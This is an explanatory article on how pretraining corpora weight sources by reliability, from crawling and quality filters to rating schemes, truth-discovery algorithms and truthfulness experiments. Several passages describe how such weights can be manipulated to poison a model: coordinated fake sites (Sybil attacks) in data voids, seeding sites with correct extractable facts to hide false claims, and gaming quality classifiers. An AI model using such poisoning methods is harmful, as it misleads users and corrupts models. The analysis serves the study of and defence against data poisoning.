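# Weighting pretraining data by source reliability, and how such weights can be manipulated

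## How training corpora are assembled and where source weights enter

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web, and the people who build the corpus have to decide how much weight to give each website, encyclopedia or archive. One way is to find out which sources are usually accurate and show the model more of their text. A model that sees more accurate text might make fewer false statements, but this method also gives extra influence to anyone who owns a reliable source or can make a source look reliable.

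A source here is the origin to which a corpus's builders attribute a document, usually a web host such as a newspaper's domain and sometimes a whole collection such as Wikipedia. Companies seldom publish how they weigh their sources, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, call curation strategies closely guarded trade secrets. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few open projects whose builders released the text and code and described what they tried.

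### From the web to a pool of clean text

Assembling a corpus starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. No crawler can fetch everything, so each host gets a crawl budget, which is the first point where a source gains or loses influence. A domain's harmonic centrality (a score for how well links connect it to the rest of the web) sets how many of its pages the crawler samples, according to Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel's reply to Hugo's *Mixture of questions* (2023) on the project's mailing list.

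That budget does not follow how useful the text is. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared 5.65 million hosts and found a correlation of −0.08 between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and how many of its fetched pages passed a quality filter. The paper estimates that a single 2024 crawl failed to fetch 58 million good pages whose addresses the crawler already had. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the affected hosts. The estimate assumes that unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones, which nobody has checked.

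Publishers can also keep their text out of a corpus by listing the crawlers they want to exclude in their site's robots.txt file, which compliant crawlers obey. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files for 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets by hand. Sixty per cent of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. A corpus can therefore lose much reliable text before any filter is applied.

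Next, a program strips the menus and page code and keeps the running text. This step determines which file formats can enter the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its corpus, Dolma 3. The team crawled academic sites and paper repositories, collected 238 million PDF files and converted them to plain text. After cleaning, those files supplied 13.6% of the final mix, and academic publishers gained that influence because of a better PDF reader.

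Rule-based filters then remove obvious junk. The Dolma 3 pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed every address on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. A blocklist is a crude source weight, since a listed host gets a weight of zero whatever it publishes. Neither this blocklist nor the one used for FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, targets false claims.

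Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, also shifts the influence of sources, but less visibly. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots would improve their models, but it helped very little. In the oldest snapshots, the procedure deleted as much as 90% of the text. When they trained one model on the remaining tenth of a 2013 snapshot and another on the deleted part, the model trained on the remaining text was worse. That text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They decided to remove duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times and gain weight that nobody assigned to it. Dolma 3 instead removes duplicates across the whole collection and keeps the most recently crawled copy of near-identical documents. A story that many sites reprint therefore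 remains under the address of whichever site was crawled last.

### What a quality classifier prefers

Billions of documents remain at this point, many of them poor. A small model called a quality classifier gives each one a quality score, which predicts how useful the document will be in training. Its builders train it on examples of text they want and text they do not want, then keep the documents that score above a threshold. The threshold can have a larger effect on how much of a source's text is kept than all the earlier steps.

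The best-known filter of this kind comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). It uses fastText, a fast and simple text classifier, to score documents by their words and pairs of adjacent words. The wanted examples were instructions with model answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5 and high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The unwanted examples were random web pages. Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Models trained on these documents averaged 41.0 across 22 benchmark tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The average fell to 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were used as the wanted examples.

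Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by having a language model, Llama 3, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a smaller model to reproduce the grades, used it to grade all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across school and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%. The filter favours pages about education, history and culture, and reduces the share about business, law, entertainment and travel.

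Neither set of labels involved fact-checking. The scores also reflect incidental features of how the classifiers were trained. Ostendorff found that the DCLM filter gives non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, a gap that is unlikely to reflect quality. Yet page scores behave partly like source weights. Across ten classifiers, Ostendorff traced roughly half of the variation in scores to differences between hosts, so a threshold applied page by page still admits much of one site and little of another.

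The quality score differs from source reliability, which is how often a source's factual claims are true. A clearly written page of bad medical advice in question-and-answer form might score well under the DCLM filter, and a writer who knows which features raise the score can aim for them. An accurate but badly scanned court record might fail. Popularity is also distinct from reliability. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 15 of their misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains. Truthfulness is a property of the trained model, the degree to which its factual statements are true as measured by a stated test. When a corpus improves a model's benchmark scores, those scores may not show whether the model became more truthful.

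### The sampling weight

Once the pool is clean, the builders decide how often the model will see each part of it. A source weight, w(s), is the factor by which they sample the documents of source s more or less often than their natural share. Upweighting means setting it above one, and a weight of zero excludes the source. If a document d from source s contains n(d) tokens, the sampler draws it with probability

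P(d) = w(s) × n(d) / Z

where Z is the sum of weight times length over every document in the pool, so that the probabilities add up to one. Summing over all the documents of a source, which together hold N(s) tokens, gives its share of the training text:

p(s) = w(s) × N(s) / Z

Training then looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the weighted loss

L(θ) = Σ p(s) × L(s, θ)

where the sum runs over all sources, and L(s, θ) is the model's average prediction error on text from s (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next). A source with a larger share pulls harder on the parameters. That is all a weight does, and nothing in the formula refers to truth.

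In a pool of 1,000 billion tokens, a source with 5 billion tokens makes up 0.5%. If that source has a weight of 4 and everything else has a weight of 1, the weighted total is 995 + 4 × 5 = 1,015 billion, and the source's share rises to 20/1,015, or about 2%. A training run of 1,000 billion tokens then includes 19.7 billion tokens from this source, so the model trains on the whole source almost four times and on the rest of the pool slightly less than once.

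The weight a small source can receive is limited because extra passes over the same text soon stop helping. Ettinger and colleagues therefore avoided repeating any part of their pool more than about four to seven times. Seven passes over a 5-billion-token source come to 35 billion tokens, only 0.6% of a run the size of theirs, so a small source cannot dominate the main run however much the developers trust it.

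Poisoning means placing text where it will enter a training corpus to change a model's behaviour. A source's weight also scales the influence of any poisoned text that enters the corpus under that source's name.

### Weights in practice, from GPT-3 to Dolma 3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI sampled the datasets it considered higher in quality more often than their size would warrant. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available tokens (3 billion of about 500 billion) but 3% of the training mix. Training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 0.44 of a pass over the filtered Common Crawl text. The developers accepted that this would cause a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely). DeepMind made a similar choice for its Chinchilla model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists Wikipedia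 at 1% of the mix, again with 3.4 passes.

Those developers wanted quality in a loose sense. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) came closer to weighting by reliability. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, "up-sampling the most factual sources" to increase its knowledge and reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models generate. This is the plainest statement of the idea from a large developer. But the passage doesn't name the sources or give their weights, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained without this up-sampling, so it shows what Meta intended but provides little evidence of the effect.

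Better filters then weakened the general case for curated collections. Li and colleagues tried replacing a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the benchmark average by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, an older and more lightly filtered corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they used their own filtered text. The result removes one easy reason for favouring reliable sources, but it does not count against such sources in themselves, because the models were small and the tasks did not specifically test truthfulness.

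Dolma 3 shows the state of open practice in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues publish each collection's token count in the pool and in the training mix. Dividing a collection's share of the mix by its share of the pool gives its effective weight.

| Collection | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Average passes | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
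| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| GitHub code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

Mathematics and code now get the extra weight that Wikipedia got in GPT-3, because of how the team chose the proportions. They trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. They used the results to estimate which mix would produce the best predictions within the limit on repetition. Some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, so accuracy affects the weights indirectly, but no step estimates the reliability of any source.

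The team weighted web pages by topic and quality score, not by site. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score, making 480 buckets. A curve for each topic sets how often pages from each band appear. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A newspaper's influence on the model therefore depends on the topics and quality scores of its pages, not on its record for accuracy.

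Source weights can also be adjusted after the main run. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on another 100 billion tokens from a different mix, a stage they call midtraining. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the main mix, but machine-written questions and answers based on it make up 3% of the midtraining mix. Flashcards made from Reddit posts make up 5.9%. Small amounts of text can have a large effect at this stage. In one trial, a run of 10 billion tokens, half of them mathematical, raised the model's score on a test of grade-school word problems by 38.2 points. The same amount of text on history or medicine might improve factual recall less. Still, text added at this stage is part of a mix of 100 billion tokens instead of nearly 6 trillion, so the same amount makes up a much larger share.

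## How the reliability of a source is estimated

None of the open pipelines described so far measures how often a source is right, so a developer who wants to weight text by reliability first needs a score for each source. People can rate sites by hand, an algorithm can compare different sites' claims about the same facts, or a model can learn to predict ratings for sites that nobody has rated. These methods measure somewhat different things and fail in different ways.

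### Ratings by people

Several organisations grade news sites. The best known is NewsGuard, a company that uses nine criteria to score each site from 0 to 100. The criteria include whether the site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. Only some of the criteria directly concern truth, so a site that blurs news and opinion loses points even if all its facts are right.

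*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) combines six sets of expert ratings into the Domain Quality Ratings, which give each of 11,520 domains a single score.

| Rating set | Domains | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Credibility and transparency |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency, coded from existing lists |
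| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and political bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Nothing new: it lists sites with low Media Bias/Fact Check ratings |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and political bias of articles |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much they trusted the site |

The team rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. Some raters grade more than one quality, so the six sets of ratings became 16 columns, with many gaps because no rater had covered every site. A machine-learning model filled each gap by predicting the missing rating from the others. The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation between sites. This combination accounted for 68% of the variation, and the team used it as the score. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart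 0.30 and Infowars 0.05. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them.

Where two sets covered the same domains, their ratings correlated at between 0.32 and 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). That is fairly good for raters with different criteria, but the six raters are not fully independent, since the Iffy index is derived from one of the others and Lasser and colleagues worked from earlier lists. The team also generated several versions of the filled-in data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most, so the completed table probably overstates their agreement.

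Raters can score the same site very differently. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. The scales aren't equivalent either. The share of rated domains that fall below 0.60 is 80% for the fact-checkers but only 29% for Ad Fontes, partly because the two groups chose different sites. A corpus builder who applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 to another scale would exclude a different set of publishers.

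The combined score also partly reflects political bias, because the 16 columns include ratings of it. An outlet with accurate facts can therefore lose points for a strong slant. Averaging reduces the effect of a single rater's quirks but keeps any bias that all the raters share, which is one reason the raters attract political disputes.

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) attempts to score sites without proprietary ratings. It merges the Iffy index with OpenSources, an older list of misleading sites, to cover 2,672 domains. A site's category (such as fake, conspiracy or mixed) provides at least half of its score. The rest comes from the Iffy score, the number of fact-checks associated with the site, its popularity and the age of its domain. Signals are often missing, and their weight then goes to the category. Only 67 of the domains had any fact-checks in Google's database, and only 704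 had a popularity rank. The scores therefore still depend mostly on human judgement. The small automatic part gives extra credit to old and popular sites, although neither age nor popularity makes a site's claims true.

### Inferring reliability from the claims themselves

Truth discovery algorithms estimate the reliability of sources by comparing what many of them claim about the same facts. A claim is probably true if reliable sources make it, and a source is probably reliable if its claims are probably true. Because each estimate depends on the other, the algorithm starts with a guess about every source and updates the two estimates in turn until they stop changing much.

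Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, set out the mathematics for questions with one true answer and n possible false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A and any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. The ratio of the two,

f(s) = n × A(s) / (1 − A(s))

is the strength of the evidence that source s adds to whatever answer it gives. If the sources are independent, the factors of all the sources behind an answer multiply. Write F(v) for the product of the factors behind answer v, or 1 if no source gives that answer. The probability that v is true is then

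P(v) = F(v) / Σ F(u)

where the sum runs over all n + 1 possible answers. The algorithm next resets A(s) to the average of P(v) over the answers that s gave, and starts again.

The paper has a small example about where five database researchers work, and it is enough to follow the loop by hand.

| Researcher | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
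| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

Site A is right all five times, site B three times and site C twice, but the algorithm starts without this information. If each question has five false answers and every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, every factor is 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20.

In round one, two sites agree on MIT for Stonebraker, so MIT scores 20 × 20 = 400. Berkeley scores 20, and the four answers that no site gave score 1 each. The probability of MIT is therefore 400/424, or 0.94. The leading answers for DeWitt and Halevy also have a probability of 0.94, and Bernstein's is almost certain. Carey's three answers tie at 20/63, or 0.32 each. Averaging the probabilities of each site's five answers gives new accuracies of 0.83 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.47 for C.

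In round two, the algorithm converts these accuracies into factors of 24.3, 9.3 and 4.5. This breaks the tie over Carey, as UC Irvine rises to 0.59 while AT&T falls to 0.23 and BEA to 0.11. The accuracies then become 0.88, 0.65 and 0.41. The algorithm finds the right answer even though no two sites agreed on this question, because site A's answers to the other four had raised its estimated accuracy.

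### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Applying this to the web is harder because pages contain sentences, which software has to turn into comparable claims. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used 16 extraction programs at Google to produce 2.8 billion triples, each made up of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Errors come from the programs far more often than from the pages, so simply counting false triples can lower a site's score for errors it didn't make.

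The paper illustrates this with eight pages. Four give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of mixed quality read the pages and together return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The Google model adds a step to the loop by first estimating whether each page contains the triple, giving more weight to extractors that have proved dependable. It then estimates which value is true, and in this example it gives "USA" a probability of 0.995. Finally, it updates its accuracy estimates for every page and extractor and repeats the process.

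The team scored only pages and websites with at least five usable triples, which left 119 million pages and 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data. They checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 had only trivial extracted facts. For example, most of the triples from one Hindi film site recorded that the films were in Hindi. The team checked only high-scoring sites, so we can't tell from this check how many good sites got low scores.

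The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who weights by links alone would underweight many accurate small sites.

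Knowledge-Based Trust matches the definition of source reliability more closely than any human rating does, but only for facts that fit into a triple. A site can get every birthplace right and still publish bad medical advice. This also suggests a low-effort attack, in which a publisher fills a site with thousands of correct, easily extracted facts and keeps the false claims in ordinary prose.

### Copies and coordinated majorities

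A more basic weakness of the loop is that it multiplies the factors as if every source had found its answers independently. *Data Fusion* adds two sites to the example. Site D copies everything from site C, and site E copies C but changes the answer for Stonebraker. C is wrong on three questions out of five, and three sites now give each of these false answers. If the loop runs as before, C gets an accuracy of 0.98 after one round, while site A, which is always right, gets 0.42. In round two, C rises above 0.99 and A drops to 0.40. Further rounds don't help, because the loop is now using C's answers to judge the other sites.

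Dong and colleagues detect copying between sites by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful sites will often agree because there is only one true answer, but they will rarely make the same error by chance. If two sites each have an accuracy of 0.8, there are five possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers, then each true answer they share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 20. Each disagreement divides the odds by five. The algorithm then gives less weight to answers from likely copiers. An answer from a near-certain copier multiplies the odds that the answer is true by about 1.8 instead of 20.

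The team tested this on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common author list was right for 71% of the books. Estimating each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies without estimating accuracy raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Also treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. Copying therefore caused more errors than differences in accuracy did. A vote among just the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

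Copy detection has to begin in the first round, before copied errors are accepted as true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that it fails when sites copy from a good source, because the sites then share few mistakes. A hundred sites that reprint one accurate news agency look like a hundred independent sources, even when the agency gets something wrong. Copy detection is also hard to scale, since checking every pair among 5.6 million websites would take almost 16 trillion comparisons. *Knowledge-Based Trust* leaves it out of its model as an open problem at web scale.

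An attacker can create many sites that make the same false claim, without copying an existing site. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence through many false identities. Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, tested this attack against four truth-discovery algorithms on a version of the bookstore data. The loop described above, without copy detection, found the right authors for 53% of books when there was one false store per book. With five false stores giving the same wrong answer, this fell to 29%, and with ten, to 6%. The accuracy of another algorithm, TruthFinder, fell from 53% to 1%. When the ten false stores each gave a different wrong answer, none of the algorithms lost any accuracy.

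The algorithms failed when the number of false sources roughly matched the number of honest sources giving the same correct answer, which was four for a typical book. An attack therefore needs the fewest false sources in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

Accuracy may collapse without warning as the number of colluders grows. On a second dataset, where about 20 people had labelled each item, the same loop was right on 96% of items with one colluder per item, 100% with five, and none with ten. The algorithm can easily identify and discount a small group of liars, but once the group is large enough, it mistakes the honest sources for the liars.

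None of the four algorithms included copy detection, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work against collusion. It would probably catch colluders who repeat the same falsehoods everywhere. Colluders who share one lie and differ elsewhere would be harder to catch, because with the numbers above, two disagreements on other questions are enough to offset the evidence of copying from one shared error.

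Outside facts can improve iterative estimates of source accuracy. Dong and colleagues at Google set the starting accuracies by checking claims against Freebase, a large public database of facts. Their model then separated true triples from false ones much better than when every source started at 0.8 (0.69 against 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Freebase also supplied the labels for that test, so some of the gain may be circular. Using a database this way also gives attackers a reason to edit it.

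### Predicting the score from links and text

A model can instead learn what highly rated sites look like and estimate ratings for the rest of the web. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest dataset for this purpose, built from Common Crawl. Each monthly snapshot contains 45 to 51 million domains, more than a billion links between them, and text from their pages.

A language model turns each site's text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A graph neural network, which combines information from a site's neighbours and their neighbours, produces a second list that represents the site's position among the links. A small network takes both lists, averaged over up to three months, and predicts the site's score. In the main task, that score is the site's Domain Quality Rating, and the network is tested on sites it did not see in training.

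| Method | Average error (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the average rating | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| An earlier method using link features | 0.145 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The paper's main result is a fall in error from 0.162 to 0.107, but the higher figure comes from a small language model that did hardly better than a constant guess. Compared with the earlier link-based method, the error falls by about a quarter. An error of 0.107 is about the gap between the New York Times (0.86) and the Guardian (0.75), which is accurate enough for rough weights. The worst error was 0.515, half the scale, so a developer couldn't safely exclude a site on the prediction alone. Text improves the predictions more than links do, and the extra months add little.

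The other task is only to predict whether a domain is credible, and accuracy on it rose from 56% to 85%. This accuracy is a poor measure of whether a site's claims are true, because about 98% of the 662,575 labelled domains come from lists built to detect phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. On these lists, a "reliable" site is one that isn't phishing, and it may still publish false claims. Only 4,818 labels come from lists of misinformation.

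Phishing and misinformation sites also have little in common. Loth and colleagues found that Google Safe Browsing, which flags phishing and malware, flagged only two of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1. Half of the domains whose age they could find were at least 14 years old, while phishing domains tend to be new. In CrediBench, a model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47% on the full test set, below the 53% that comes from giving the same answer every time. Kondrup and colleagues do not report how well the full model does on misinformation sites alone, which would be more useful. The 85% shows that links and text can identify fraudulent websites, which a corpus builder may well want to remove, but it is not evidence that the model can tell an accurate newspaper from an inaccurate one.

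Even the ratings task measures only agreement with raters, and no step checks whether a claim is true. The same is true of models that score individual articles. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained one on a weighted average of three raters' scores for the publisher. To get examples of worse text, they damaged articles and cut the scores in proportion to the damage, by 50% for altered numbers and 15% for misspelled common words. A model trained this way can learn to recognize damaged text and the style of well-rated publishers, so it may give a high score to a false article written fluently in that style.

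Predictions from links also go out of date quickly. Only 19% of the links in CrediBench appeared in all three months. A model that used links alone was 73% accurate in the month it was trained on and 48% accurate a month later, while one that also used text stayed at 81%. A developer who relied on links alone would have to retrain the model for every crawl.

### Sites without a rating

The 11,520 rated domains are about one in 4,000 of the domains in a CrediBench snapshot. They are larger than average, so they must hold a bigger share of the text than that, but most of the web has no human rating. Knowledge-Based Trust covered about a fifth of the websites in its data. The weight a developer gives to unrated sites will therefore probably affect more of the corpus than the ratings do. A weight of zero would discard most of the web, including many accurate specialist sites, while a weight of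 one would treat a newly registered propaganda site the same as a local newspaper that nobody has reviewed. CRED-1 can't determine the right weight because it lists only sites with known problems, and a site's absence from the list isn't evidence either way about its reliability.

Coverage is worst outside English. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) reports that the Domain Quality Ratings are largely for English-language sites, with some in languages such as Italian, Russian and German. CRED-1 is also biased toward English-language sites. If a developer upweights only rated sites, the English-language press gains influence over the model simply because more of its sites have been rated. Ratings also go out of date. Williams and colleagues could get no data for 193 of the rated domains, most of which appeared to be dead or inactive.

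A single score per host is also a poor measure when the host has many authors. Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Medium, WordPress and nine other domains from their analysis because they are not conventional news sites, but such platforms hold a great deal of text. Quality also varies within ordinary publishers' sites. Low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from the Associated Press, and Ostendorff's comparison of quality scores found that about half of the variation was between pages on the same host. Scoring each page separately would be fairer, but a page rarely provides enough data. In Google's data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five triples, so the team often had to merge pages from the same site before it could estimate their accuracy. A false page on a mostly accurate site is then rated as more accurate than it is.

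## Does favouring reliable sources make models more truthful?

The case for weighting by reliability is that a language model learns roughly how often each answer follows a question in its training text. If a larger share of that text gives the true answer, the model should be more likely to give it too.

### A toy model of source weights

Suppose that r trusted documents state the truth about some question and u other documents all state the same falsehood. If the trusted documents have weight w and the others have weight 1, the truth's share of the weighted statements is

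wr / (wr + u)

| Trusted and other documents | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 7 | w = 9 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 30, u = 70 | 30% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 90% |
| r = 10, u = 90 | 10% | 31% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| r = 1, u = 99 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| r = 0, u = 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 50% line matters most in practice, because a model that reproduces these shares and always gives its most likely answer will repeat the falsehood until w passes u/r. With 10 trusted documents against 90, that takes a weight above 9. Ettinger and colleagues avoided more than about seven passes over any text when they built Dolma 3. Under that limit, if the rest of the pool gets one pass, the weight can't go above 7 and the truth's share can't exceed 44%. A developer could raise the weight to 14, and the truth's share to 61%, by showing the model only half of the other documents, but the model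 would lose whatever else it might have learned from the missing half.

No weight helps when r is 0, as in a data void. Weighting also can't make the model more accurate on a question than the trusted sources are. If two of the 10 trusted documents repeat the falsehood, the truth's share is 40% at w = 9 and never exceeds 80% at any weight. The limit depends on how often trusted sources are right on that particular question, which a site's overall rating may not show.

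A smaller w is enough when the false documents disagree. If the 90 split evenly between three falsehoods, each appears in only 30 documents, and the truth becomes the most common answer once w is above 3.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this sort of counting on small models trained from scratch. Each maths problem in the corpus appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, close to an even split. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0%, measured against every error that could have occurred. Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors followed a single rule. When the share of false solutions rose to 60%, the model gave the false solution a higher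 probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

So the toy model seems about right for a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same form, as they would in a coordinated campaign, and a little pessimistic for scattered errors. The problems were synthetic, and the largest model in the study had about 3 billion parameters, but Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia text altered consistently, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

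### What the toy model leaves out

Even when documents have equal weights, their style can affect how much they influence a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on these texts, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small dataset. When newspaper-style and novel-style texts conflicted, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of test statements. Against social media style, the figure was 60.7%. Well-spelled text had a similar advantage over misspelled text. Established newspapers may therefore already have more influence than their number of documents suggests, but so may a fake site that copies their style.

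A model also carries patterns from one fact over to another. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mentions the red shoes of Brand A 1,000 times as often as the blue shoes of Brand B. A model trained on it may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. Every document in this example is accurate, so reliability weights would not prevent the error. Liu and colleagues blame factual errors mainly on this kind of imbalance, not on polluted data. If they are right, even perfect reliability weights would fail to prevent many factual errors.

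Favouring reliable sources could also make a model more truthful on questions that those sources never discuss. Joshi and colleagues, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), trained small models on arithmetic written by simulated authors, some more truthful than others. When the data contained a recognisable group of truthful authors, the models gave correct answers higher probability for more truthful authors. Extra text from reliable sources might teach a model to recognise such a group and generalise from it.

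Favouring reliable sources makes models more truthful only if true and false statements tend to appear in different documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some support from news articles, where two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report of a cancelled meeting would also contain "false" events, and the result is weak evidence that errors cluster. Fine-tuned models can also learn to repeat what the more reliable of two named sources says, according to *Taken out of context* (2023), which would be a different way to make models more truthful.

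Finally, further training after pretraining may strengthen or hide the effect of the weights. Some effects of pretraining survive it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that each year between the date of the pretraining text and the date of the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test. On the other hand, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes models that were 12 to 30 percentage points more factual when trained on their own statements, filtered by signals from inside the model, than when trained on accurate reference text. If later training can change factual accuracy that much, the effect of source weights may be hard to see in a finished product.

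### Quality filters and missing sources

Most of the evidence concerns quality filters, so it matters whether these happen to favour accurate sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that learns from word patterns to separate books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with this many articles even a fairly small gap would probably have been detectable. Each article took its outlet's rating, so some in the low group were surely accurate, but a filter that tracked reliability should still have separated the groups at least a little.

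The filter did track topic, style and, indirectly, wealth. The same team scored articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5. Schools in urban areas, and in places with more graduates and more expensive houses, had higher average scores. Each of these social effects was modest. Doubling local house prices was associated with a gain of about one point, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. A corpus builder who used this score as a stand-in for reliability would favour long, formal writing and introduce some social bias.

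Filtering can still change what a model does. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of two open corpora, C4 and the Pile. They used the quality filter Google had used for its PaLM model, which gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised the average score on question-answering tasks by 2.5%, while removing the highest-scoring 27% lowered it by 3.1%. But the quality filter also made the models generate more toxic text.

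They also removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, which amounts to setting its weight to zero.

| Removed from the Pile | Share of the corpus | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| PubMed (biomedical research) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |

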